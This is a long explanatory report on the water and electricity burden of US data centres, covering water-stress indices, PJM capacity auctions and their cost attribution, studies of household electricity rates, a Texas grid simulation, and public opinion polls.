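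### Why Northern Virginia scores so low

The more than 290 data centres around Washington, DC evaporate about 15 million gallons of water on a peak day. Akinade and colleagues calculate that this is 1.9% of the 800 million gallons a day that three large utilities can deliver. A big metropolitan water system can absorb a demand that would overwhelm a small town's.

But pooling the utilities hides differences between them. Loudoun Water, which serves many of the data centres, had a design capacity of 70 MGD in 2022. Data centres in its area withdrew 10.9 MGD on their peak day in 2024, some of it non-drinking water. If they evaporated 75% of that, Loudoun's index would be close to 12%, six times the regional figure.

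Loudoun's peak is also low because many of its data centres use dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that if all of them used evaporative cooling in summer, they would need 20 to 50 MGD of capacity. Loudoun Water had less than 30 MGD available in 2022. Han and colleagues call the difference "unmet" demand, meaning water that data centres would use if the utility had it. Water statistics omit this demand, and the data centres draw more power from the grid instead.

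### Rivers and pipes

A utility can have large pipes and an overstretched water source, or the reverse. To measure stress on the source, Akinade and colleagues report a separate index that two of them developed earlier. It divides a facility's withdrawal by the river flow available in a drought after 30% is set aside for the environment. A standard 250 MW data centre would take 42.8% of that available flow in Phoenix and almost none in The Dalles, where the Columbia River is very large. All the data centres in Phoenix together would take 103%.

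Phoenix can still meet demand because canals and reservoirs bring in and store water from elsewhere, including the Colorado River. This makes the city less vulnerable to a dry local river but dependent on a source with shortages of its own. In The Dalles, the near-zero score reflects conditions on the Columbia River, but the city relies mainly on the small Dog River. The Columbia's flow adds little to the city's supply without a new intake, treatment plant and mains.

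Henderson, near Las Vegas, shows why a town needs both measures. It has the lowest index of the ten sites because the regional utilities can treat 900 MGD. Yet water is scarce in the region, and Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. A developer who looked only at spare treatment capacity would miss that scarcity.

In the short term, pipes are usually the first constraint. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of water, energy and planning specialists in Atlanta, concludes that Georgia's cities and counties come under strain before its river basins do, because data centres typically buy treated water from municipal systems. It also notes that developers often choose sites south of Atlanta, where state officials consider the water sources too small for large public supplies.

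A campus draws more water from its source than its water bill shows, because some treated water leaks before it reaches the meter. Masanet therefore distinguishes water taken from nature from water that enters a facility. US utilities lose about 19.5% of treated water to leaks and other unbilled uses. At that rate, a utility must treat about 1.24 gallons for every gallon it sells.

### Water used by power plants

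Neither the national estimate by Han and colleagues nor the Water Consumption Impact index includes the water that power plants use to generate electricity for data centres. This indirect use is typically larger than direct use, but it seldom passes through the host town's pipes. Leaving it out is therefore reasonable when a town is deciding whether to approve a water connection, but it is a serious omission when someone compares evaporative with dry cooling, because dry cooling needs more electricity, and generating it may consume water in another river basin.

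Estimates of indirect water use depend heavily on how researchers treat hydropower. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and an analyst can attribute all, some or none of that loss to electricity generation. Masanet found that many studies do not make their choice clear.

Location also makes the burden hard to measure. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) assigns water used on site to river basins and water used by power plants to grid regions. But it scores water stress in each grid region by averaging conditions at the data centres, weighted by their size. The score would therefore understate water stress in a region with data centres in wet places and power plants in dry ones.

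### "Water positive" and "pipe neutral"

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fund projects that restore or replenish water, and several companies have pledged to become "water positive", meaning they would return more water than their data centres consume. Companies count the benefit by volume, often across wide areas, so a project in one river basin can offset consumption in another.

The volume of water a data centre consumes is a poor measure of its local burden because water scarcity varies by place and season. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, match each facility to its own watershed because the same consumption can do more harm in one watershed than in another. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) also accounts for season, with a monthly factor that rises above 1 when water stress is above average. Water stress in the 20 largest US data centre markets changes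 substantially during the year.

Suppose a campus consumes 10 million gallons in July, when the local water-stress factor is 3, and pays for a project that returns 12 million gallons in January, when the factor is 0.5. The company is water positive by volume, but it has taken 30 million stress-weighted gallons and returned only 6 million. Even a July project on the same river would not help a town whose pump station is already at its limit.

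Han and colleagues propose a "pipe neutral" rule to deal with the pump station. A data centre would add as much peak capacity to the local system as it reserves. They score the result like this:

score = (capacity added − capacity reserved) ÷ capacity available before the project

In the invented town, the campus needs 1.8 MGD and the water system has 1.5 MGD to spare. If the developer adds no capacity, the score is −1.2, and a score below −1 means the town cannot serve the campus. If the developer pays for 2 MGD of new capacity, the score is about +0.13 and the town ends up with slightly more spare capacity than before.

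This rule meets the test of place, and also that of season if the new works can deliver on the hottest days. Its weakness is that new works can still strain the water source. In Botetourt County, where Google plans a campus, the developer would reportedly pay about $300 million for water works. But according to a county record, raising the campus's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day will leave less water for other communities and require a new source, which can take 20 years to develop. Google's wells and groundwater rights in The Dalles likewise added capacity at some risk to the aquifer.

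The score also depends on figures that companies often keep confidential. Han and colleagues cite Amazon's pledge of up to $400 million in Louisiana as an example of a positive contribution. But the water capacity it will pay for is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot calculate whether that capacity will exceed what the campuses use.

Repairing leaks in the host town's mains would free water that the town already treats, without a new source. The repairs would count as a full offset only if the savings were available on the campus's peak days. Small, ageing systems tend to leak the most and have the least money and staff for repairs. Akinade and colleagues looked for evidence that AI tools for finding leaks and managing demand had offset a nearby data centre's water use at full scale, and found none.

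## What capacity auctions show about electricity costs

Unlike a water shortage, a shortage of power plants affects a whole region, so people hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre can pay for it. In PJM's territory, customers pay part of this cost through the capacity auction, which pays plants in advance to be available when demand peaks.

### How PJM sets the price

Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, describe the process for New Jersey's utility regulator. It works roughly like this:

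1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a delivery year, which runs from June to May. Utilities report the large new loads they expect, and most future data centres enter the forecast this way.
2. PJM adds a reserve large enough that it should have to cut customers off on no more than about one day in ten years. The current target is 20% more installed capacity than the forecast peak.
3. PJM rates each type of plant by how much it contributes when supply is tight. A battery that can run for eight hours counts for 70% of its full output.
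4. Owners offer their capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first and stops where they meet its demand curve, which gives a higher price the scarcer supply is.
5. Every accepted plant receives the price at that point, the clearing price, even if its owner offered to take less.
6. PJM charges the companies that supply retail customers, broadly in proportion to their customers' peak demand, and those companies pass the charge on.

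The current curve is so steep that the price halves as supply rises from 99% to 101.5% of what PJM requires. That is a difference of about 3,900 MW in a region that needs 156,000 MW. For comparison, Meta plans 5,000 MW for its Louisiana campus.

All capacity sells at a single clearing price, so a small increase in demand can raise costs for every customer. Suppose the owners of existing plants offer 99 MW at $100 per megawatt-day or less, and the next offer is $300. Customers who need 99 MW pay $9,900 a day. If a data centre then adds 1 MW of demand, the price rises to $300 for all 100 MW and the total to $30,000. The data centre pays $300 of that, and the other customers pay $29,700, three times as much as before for the same capacity.

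### From the auction to a household

A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak needs 0.003 MW of capacity. Multiplying that by 365 days and the clearing price gives a simplified yearly charge. The prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total for the auction | Charge for a 3 kW peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $32 |
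| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $356 |

The last three prices are at a cap. The increase from $32 to $356 a year comes to $27 a month, but not every household will pay that much more. Some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from the auction price. Some places also started from a higher price, such as New Jersey, where it was already $53.31 in 2024/25 and the same household would have paid $58 that year.

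Capacity is also only one part of the wholesale cost of power. Its share rose from 6.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Most of the increase came in June 2025, when the price of $269.92 took effect and capacity went from about $4 to $18 per megawatt-hour. Over the whole year, though, the cost of electricity itself rose by more than the cost of capacity, which accounts for about a third of the increase in wholesale costs between 2024 and 2025.

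### Re-running the auction without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centres add to capacity costs. It removes their demand from the forecast, works out where the auction would then have cleared, and compares the resulting total cost with the actual one. One version of the calculation removes demand only from data centres that do not exist yet, while another includes existing ones too.

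For the July 2026 auction, which covers 2028/29, the monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38%, to data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that over four auctions it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%, to them.

| Delivery year | Actual total | Attributed to data centres | Total without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | $5.4 billion |
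| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | $10.1 billion |

In the 2026/27 auction, data centres raised the total cost of capacity by 82.1%. Nearly all of that increase came from higher prices, because they increased the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

Data centres' share of the cost has fallen even though their demand in PJM's forecast more than doubled between the first and third of these auctions, from 7,927 to 17,071 MW. The share fell because PJM introduced a price cap and floor for 2026/27. The cap holds down the actual total, and the floor holds up the total in the re-run. The percentages that Lahvis and colleagues quote from the monitor imply that, without the cap and floor, data centres would have accounted for about 74% of the cost in both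 2026/27 and 2027/28.

Unbuilt data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction, Utility Dive reported. PJM later holds smaller auctions to adjust for changes in the forecast, but these do not change the price of capacity it has already bought. Speculative requests can therefore raise bills even if developers never build the data centres.

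### Other causes of the same increase

The re-run is a sound way to estimate what the auction would have cost without data centres, but a weaker guide to how much of the cost they are responsible for. In a market this tight, removing 17,000 MW of household air conditioning would also lower the price sharply. The argument for singling out data centres is that the air conditioners were already there, while data centres account for almost all the growth in demand.

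Data centres account for only part of the price increase in 2025/26. The monitor's figures imply that without them the price would have averaged about $110, still almost four times the previous year's. PJM had just changed how it rates power plants, after many gas plants failed in a winter storm in December 2022, and the new ratings reduced the capacity that owners could offer.

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that PJM got those ratings wrong. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on energy and data centres, and spent six months rebuilding PJM's model. By their estimate, PJM undercounts its existing plants by about 4 GW because it ignores the extra output of gas turbines in cold air and the freeze protection that owners have added since 2022. They put the cost at $6.7 billion for 2025/26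 and $4.9 billion for 2026/27.

The market monitor has also argued that past winter failures may not predict future ones well. PJM replies that there is too little evidence to conclude that the risk of many plants failing together has gone away. Consultants hired by PJM suggested improvements but found the model generally reasonable. The $12 billion is therefore an estimate of the cost of a disputed assumption, and it would be a real saving only if the plants performed as well in the next bad storm as SemiAnalysis expects.

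For 2025/26, SemiAnalysis's $6.7 billion and the monitor's $9.3 billion add up to $16 billion, more than the whole auction cost. The two figures can both be right because, when supply barely falls short, fixing either problem lowers the price, so each calculation counts some of the same money. For the same reason, other causes can account for more than 54% of the cost even if data centres caused 46% of it.

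Delays in adding new plants are another cause. New gas projects in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years to get from an application to a connection agreement, and manufacturers of large turbines have long order backlogs. Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less in the July 2026 auction than in the previous one, mainly because of planned shutdowns, while new plants and upgrades added only 525 MW. PJM blames the shortfall in the 2027/28 auction on a combination of data centre demand and supply-chain problems.

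### How much of the cost data centres pay themselves

Data centres pay capacity charges like any other customer, so they cover part of the cost they cause. In the 2027/28 auction they made up about 10% of forecast peak demand. If all of them open on time and pay in proportion, they will cover roughly $1.7 billion of the $16.4 billion total. Other customers will pay about $14.7 billion, which is $4.8 billion more than the $9.9 billion in the re-run. Data centres will cover the rest of the $6.5 billion increase. If the unbuilt data centres do not open, other customers will pay more of that increase.

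The money goes to the owners of power plants, most of which already existed. In 2025, an existing efficient combined-cycle gas plant needed about $149 per megawatt-day to justify staying open, and it also earns money from selling electricity. At $325, much of the payment is extra profit for that plant. The higher price could be worth paying if it led companies to build new plants, but after several years of high prices they have added very little capacity.

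### Capping the price

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators about the auction in December 2024. The resulting settlement set a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. In April 2026, the regulators extended both limits to two more auctions.

PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without the limits. The price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. The total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM would have bought only 77 MW more capacity. At the lower price, the household in the earlier example would have paid $607.

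The simulation reuses the offers that owners made with the cap in place, so it leaves out plants that nobody proposed because of the cap. The consultancy Brattle's higher estimates of the auction price a new gas plant needs range from nearly $400 to more than $500. A cap of $325 is too low for such a plant but more than most existing plants need. Julia Hoos of the analysis firm Aurora Energy said the July result showed that the system fails to bring in new capacity or encourage customers to cut demand, and she warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Offers from customers willing to cut their demand fell slightly in July, despite the high price.

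### A separate auction for new plants

If only new plants need the higher price, PJM could pay it only to them. The market monitor wants data centres to bring their own new generation. Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026), those that don't would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts, and PJM would exclude their demand from its main auction. Bowring says technology companies cannot otherwise keep their White House pledge.

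PJM's own version is a one-time "backstop" auction to fill the 6,831 MW gap left by the July auction. It would offer new capacity a fixed price for up to 15 years, averaging no more than $555 per megawatt-day. Filling the whole gap at that limit would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Letting the main auction's price rise to roughly the same level would have cost $13.3 billion, because every existing plant would have received that price too.

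The difficulty is deciding who commits to paying the $1.4 billion. PJM can charge the companies that supply electricity in each area, but only a state can ensure they pass the cost to data centres rather than households. Without a state rule, PJM may spread the cost across all the suppliers in an area according to peak demand. Boswall and colleagues object that the contracts would run to 2043 without a committed buyer. A data centre can avoid the charge by contracting for its own power plant, and taking part does not get it a faster grid connection.

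FERC largely accepted the plan on 29 September, the day before PJM had meant to start taking offers, but suspended it for five months. FERC's main concern was how PJM would divide the cost. PJM filed a revised plan a month later that would open bidding on 1 March 2027 and charge each area according to its growth in large loads (PJM, 2026).

By then the gap was in doubt because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If PJM had bought the full amount in October, as first planned, it could have committed customers for 15 years to more than 6,000 MW not needed under the new forecasts.

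### Own generation and curtailment

A data centre that brings a new power plant adds supply along with its demand, so it puts less pressure on the auction price. According to the American Public Power Association, the market monitor expects this to limit or remove the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, though existing data centres would still affect the price. But turbines are in short supply, so a company that buys one for its own campus may be taking it from a plant that would have served everyone.

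Curtailment requires no new power plants, because PJM has to buy capacity for a customer only if it intends to serve that customer at peak demand. PJM's curtailment plan would have let large loads connect before there was enough generation for them, as long as PJM could cut their supply first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of that plan in October. The backstop plan includes a narrower option, which lets PJM buy less capacity if large customers commit to reducing their demand.

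### The December auction and the forecast

The next main auction covers 2029/30. State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone it until it had removed data centres from the forecast, saying that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). On 27 November the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to order a delay. FERC had not ruled on the request, and PJM still planned to take bids from 9 to 15 December, with a cap of $337.83 (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

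The forecast can be too high or too low. In summer 2025, the large loads that utilities had told PJM to expect did not appear in three of its zones, but demand was 14% above forecast in northern Illinois and 12% above in Dominion's territory. If PJM leaves data centres out of its forecast and they then open, it will have bought no capacity for them, and some customers will have to wait for power or risk losing it at peak demand. PJM has since tightened its rules so that a large new load counts as firm only if the customer has committed money and has a contract or similar obligation.

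A modest cut in the forecast might not lower the price. The July auction fell so far short that, on the current demand curve, PJM would have had to remove roughly 9,000 MW of peak demand before the price dropped below the cap. The lower forecasts that could shrink the backstop to 630 MW remove less than that, so they would have left the bill at $16.4 billion, even though the 2028/29 shortage would have looked much smaller. The savings the advocates expect therefore depend on a deep cut, closer to the monitor's proposal to take data centres out of the main auction.

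Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, has asked FERC for a different fix, a "prompt" auction held shortly before the delivery year, as Howland (2026) reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. By then PJM would know much better which proposed data centres were going ahead. But there would be no time to build a power plant in response to the auction price, so new plants would need some other source of long-term income.

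## Statistical studies and simulations of household bills

PJM's capacity auctions determine only part of a household's bill, which also covers fuel, wires and the running of power plants. A large new customer can raise some of those other costs while helping to pay for others. Estimates of the net effect range from a fall in household rates over the past decade to an increase of about $16 a month in Texas by 2030.

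### When a new customer lowers the bill

Suppose existing users need 1,000 MW, which costs them $100 million a year, or $100,000 per megawatt. A data centre then takes another 500 MW, and everyone pays the same charge per megawatt.

- If the data centre adds $30 million of cost, the charge falls to about $86,700. Existing users save $13.3 million a year.
- If it adds $90 million, the charge rises to about $126,700. Existing users pay $26.7 million more.

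The break-even point is $50 million, where the newcomer costs $100,000 per megawatt like everyone else. Under equal charges, existing users gain whenever the newcomer's added cost per megawatt is below the existing average. If existing users need *Q* megawatts at a cost of *C*, and the newcomer takes *q* megawatts and adds a cost of *A*:

change in existing users' bill = (*Q* × *A* − *q* × *C*) ÷ (*Q* + *q*)

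In practice, large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, partly because they use less of the local distribution network. Households may therefore gain less than the formula implies.

The added cost also includes any increase in the price of power that existing users were already buying, as in PJM's auctions. If that increase costs existing users $25 million in the first case, their saving of $13.3 million becomes a loss of $11.7 million.

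Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, derive the same condition from a model of how utilities expand, and argue that nearly all of the United States meets it. In the mid-2010s, wholesale power in the Northeast cost around 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, while customers nationally paid an average of 12 cents. A new gas plant adds just under 4 cents in fixed costs, even after a recent 60% rise in construction costs. Supplying a new customer would therefore cost about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the average price.

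That leaves a margin of 4 cents, but the calculation leaves out new transmission lines and uses a wholesale price that is a decade old. The model also assumes that utilities can build as much as they need. Watten and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a large increase in demand can cost more in a competitive market, because existing plants also earn the higher price.

### A comparison of 48 states

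The same paper tests the theory on residential prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Directly comparing states that have many data centres with states that have few could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Data centres would then appear to lower prices that would have been low anyway.

Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, something that influences where data centres go but has no other connection to electricity prices. Watten and colleagues use the length of interstate highway that federal planners mapped out for each state in 1947. Telecom companies often laid fibre-optic cable along those highways, and data centres need fibre. The researchers predict each state's data centre capacity from its planned highway length, population and economic output. They then compare electricity revenue from households with the predicted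 capacity, holding household consumption fixed.

One study finds that a 10% increase in data centre capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. By its calculation, data centres reduced the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. The study describes the capacity growth behind that reduction as 160%, but the figure is 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, which means roughly a fivefold increase.

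### How well the result holds up

Planned highways, the instrument, only weakly predict data centre capacity. The first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8 in the main estimate, below the common rule of thumb of 10. If the instrument is valid, a test designed for weak instruments puts the true effect between 0.4 and 3.5 times the main estimate. Every value in that range is a fall in price, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

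The validity of planned highway length as an instrument is harder to establish. Among states with similar populations and economies, those with more planned highway tend to be larger and more thinly settled, and they may have cheaper power for unrelated reasons, such as land for wind farms. Because planned highway length never changes, the researchers cannot use it to compare a state with its own past, so they compare states within the same region. Texas, California, Florida and New York are each treated as their own region, so they contribute nothing to the estimate.

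Watten and colleagues find an effect of zero when they use only year-to-year changes, which removes permanent differences between states. They suggest that the savings take time to appear, but the same pattern would arise if states with long highways had always had cheaper electricity. It would be useful to check whether planned highway length already predicted low prices before 2015. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the instrument is much stronger, with an F-statistic of 21.6, and the estimated fall in price is half as large.

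Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, whose main funders, utilities, gain from rising demand. That is a reason to want independent replication, though the paper reports the zero result and the smaller estimate alongside the main one.

The larger limitation is that the data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity charges reached customers in June 2025. The method also compares states with one another, so it misses any cost that data centres impose on the whole country. It counts only each state's own data centres, so if campuses in Virginia raise bills in Maryland, it misses that harm too. Watten and colleagues tried to measure the effect on neighbouring states, but the instrument was far too weak for that estimate, with an F-statistic below 1.

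The study is good evidence against a large increase in household rates in the states that hosted data centres before 2025, but weaker evidence that data centres cut those rates by 6%.

### What happened to prices in each state

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases. This fits the idea that growing demand can hold rates down, but the correlation does not prove it, because cheap power also attracts large users.

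LBNL's latest figures, in *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), run through 2025. Utility Dive reported that residential rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 27% for industry. After inflation, the average price for all customers was only 3% higher than in 2019, and 6% lower than in 2010.

Regional changes in rates varied widely around the national average. After inflation, rates rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California and more than 4 cents in Maine. The laboratory attributes much of California's increase to spending on the network, including work to prevent wildfires. Falling sales added to the increases in California, New York and New England because utilities had fewer kilowatt-hours over which to spread their fixed costs.

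Virginia has the most data centres of any state, yet Watten and colleagues found that its residential rates rose by about the national average. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also attributes recent increases to several causes, including volatile gas prices, network spending and storm repairs. Data centres are therefore not necessarily the main reason a household's bill has gone up since 2019.

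### Estimates that point the other way

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) found that data centre growth raised electricity prices in US counties between 1995 and 2020. They estimated the effect using instrumental variables, including distance to long-haul fibre routes.

The size of that increase is unclear because the paper may mislabel its electricity figures. It gives them as percentage changes, which would make the effect about 0.9% for each near-tripling of data centre revenue. But the average county's price would then have risen by only 3.8% in 25 years, whereas US electricity prices rose by around half, or nearly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the figures are in dollars instead, the effect is about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

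The effect nearly disappeared when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state. Data centres may have grown fastest in states where prices were rising for other reasons. But the researchers built county prices from averages for whole utilities, so two counties with the same utility have the same price even if only one has data centres. A comparison within a state could easily miss a real effect.

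Alvarez and colleagues again report higher electricity prices in a revised version that uses a new instrument, with the increase emerging some time after data centres arrive. The new instrument does not predict county outcomes before the modern expansion, and passing a similar check would strengthen the highway study.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared places before and after a data centre opened and found an increase of about 5% in areas where they could measure the effect cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. Alvarez and colleagues object that developers choose those places partly for their power supply and expected growth, which could distort the comparison.

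*Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor, models which power plants run in each hour across the country. It estimates that existing data centres raised wholesale prices by 3 to 5% on average.

Higher wholesale prices need not mean higher household rates. Suppose that before data centres arrive, households pay 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, made up of 4 cents for wholesale power and 8 cents for fixed costs. Data centres then come to account for 4.5% of sales, about their national share in 2024, and raise wholesale prices by 4%:

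- The higher wholesale price adds 0.16 cents to the household rate.
- If data centres pay the same rate toward fixed costs as everyone else, they take 0.36 cents off it, and households gain overall.
- If data centres pay half that rate, they take off only about 0.18 cents, and the two effects almost cancel out.

This example assumes the utility needs no new equipment. It shows how the Dallas estimate and the highway study could both be right, and how much the result depends on what data centres pay toward the existing grid.

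### Texas in 2030

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, look ahead instead. They took 371 Texas data centre projects with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW by 2030, placed each at its reported location and assumed that it would run at about 90% of capacity. They then estimated the cost to households in three steps:

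1. A planning model chooses the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and transmission. It gives wholesale prices with and without the data centres.
2. An engineering model removes one line at a time from an artificial copy of the Texas grid. The researchers then price upgrades for the lines that data centres would overload.
3. They divide the cost of those upgrades among customers according to their use at the highest peak in each of four summer months, which is how Texas divides transmission costs.

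With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The line upgrades cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year, and add 0.52 cents. The total increase is 1.64 cents, 68% of it from higher wholesale prices. The table converts the main cases into a monthly bill for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

| Case | Increase per kilowatt-hour | Increase per month |
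|---|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| Weather of 2019 to 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 cents | $12.80 to $22.60 |
| New gas plants allowed beside data centres | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| Data centres pay nothing toward the new lines | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |

The model covers only May to October, so the increase in the main case totals about $98 over six months. A house that uses 1,500 kilowatt-hours in a hot month would pay $24.60 more for that month. Households on fixed-price contracts would not pay the increase until they renewed.

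Putting gas plants beside the data centres helps mainly because it lowers wholesale prices. The result assumes that these plants cost no more than others. If they cost 50% more, the model builds about as much new transmission as when gas plants are limited to existing sites. Because turbines are in short supply, the 0.92-cent figure looks optimistic. It also excludes the effect of the plants' pollution on people living nearby.

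The last case in the table is also plausible. Texas charges for transmission according to use at only four peaks, so a data centre that cut its demand at those times could avoid much of the cost. A state law passed in 2025 requires a review of this charging method.

### If developers don't build every project

Zhou and colleagues assume that developers complete every announced project, which is unlikely given how far requests fell once AEP Ohio's tariff required a financial commitment. Even completed campuses may use less power than modelled, because operators tend to reserve more capacity than they need. About 8 GW of the 38.9 GW was already operating, so Texans' bills may include part of the projected increase.

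The researchers tested smaller amounts of demand, but only for wholesale prices:

| Share of the data centre demand | Wholesale increase per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 cents |
| 50% | 0.71 cents |
| 75% | 0.76 cents |
| 100% | 1.12 cents |

Halving the demand removes only about a third of the wholesale increase, because even the smaller demand requires new plants, and market prices must rise enough to pay for them. If the transmission charge also fell by half, the total increase would be close to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or $10 a month.

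Households would be worse off if Texas built the lines and the data centres never came. On the model's figures, existing customers would then owe the full $2.7 billion a year, or about $7.50 a month for the same household.

### What the Texas model leaves out

Some omissions make the estimate too low. Zhou and colleagues capped prices at the Texas market's limit of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, but the new plants in their model recover much of their cost in the few hours when prices go higher. Without the cap, the wholesale increase would be 2.4 to 2.7 cents. The researchers also ran a version closer to how Texas actually prices scarce supply, in which the wholesale increase fell to 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but rose to between 2.34 and 2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years.

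Another omission makes the estimate too high. The model includes what households would pay for new lines but leaves out what they would save if data centres helped pay for the existing transmission network. Data centres would pay about 30% of the cost of the new lines. If they also paid 30% of the cost of the existing network, and that network cost $6.3 billion a year, the saving would cancel the whole transmission charge but not the wholesale increase.

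The two grid models also give different estimates of how much transmission Texas would need. New lines cost $140 million a year in the planning model and $2.7 billion in the engineering model, so the wholesale prices are calculated for a different grid from the one households pay for. The planning model's average Texas price for May to October 2021 was $37.50 per megawatt-hour, close to the actual $37.00, but the model reproduced daily prices poorly. Zhou and colleagues say their results are not forecasts of actual bills. The direction of the wholesale effect is more certain than the figure of 1.64 cents.

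Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, project that data centres will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to national consumer price inflation in 2030. Electricity makes up a little over 1% of consumer spending, so this implies that data centres would add very roughly 3 to 11 percentage points to electricity price inflation that year.

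### How far the findings conflict

The highway study and the Texas simulation mostly describe different conditions. Between 2015 and 2024, developers added 21.3 GW of data centre capacity in the 48 states that Watten and colleagues studied. The Texas scenario has nearly twice as much in one state by 2030. National electricity demand was flat or falling for much of the earlier period, so many utilities could serve data centres with equipment they already had. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

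The two studies differ on what happens when new plants are needed. Watten and colleagues expect average prices to fall as long as new supply costs less than the existing average. Zhou and colleagues find that household costs rise even when their model builds the cheapest mix of plants and lines. Much of the difference comes from how customers pay for generation. In Louisiana, a regulated utility charges them for the cost of its own plants, so a new plant does not make power from an old one more expensive. In Texas, when demand raises the market price, old plants earn more too.

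PJM's market monitor estimates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, to wholesale costs from January to July 2026 through the capacity market alone (Utility Dive, 2026). This increase is close to the wholesale increase that Zhou and colleagues project for Texas, and it occurred outside the period that Watten and colleagues studied.

The highway study by Watten and colleagues and the county study by Alvarez and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both cover 2015 to 2020 and rely on the historical geography of fibre networks, but Watten and colleagues find savings that seem to grow with time, while Alvarez and colleagues find price increases that emerge later. The highway result covers households and the county study covers all customers, but this doesn't explain the conflict, because Watten and colleagues also found small price falls for businesses.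 At least one of the instruments probably captures the effect of something other than data centres.

Price increases caused by a shortage may also be temporary. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, warns that costs could shift to consumers because data centres are built faster than power plants and transmission lines. If supply catches up and the data centres stay, they could still lower the average cost of the grid. Repeating the state comparison with prices from 2025 and 2026 would be a much harder test of the highway result, because data centres grew quickly in those years while supply in PJM was short.

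## Polls, ballots and counts of blocked projects

*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that half of US adults say data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August. Research on whether data centres raise household bills is mixed. Opinions, votes and project outcomes should be treated separately, because most people who dislike data centres never get to vote on one, and developers also drop projects that nobody opposed.

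### What people tell pollsters

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, about 70% of Americans opposed "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". The poll surveyed 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed and 27% in favour. In the same poll, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*.

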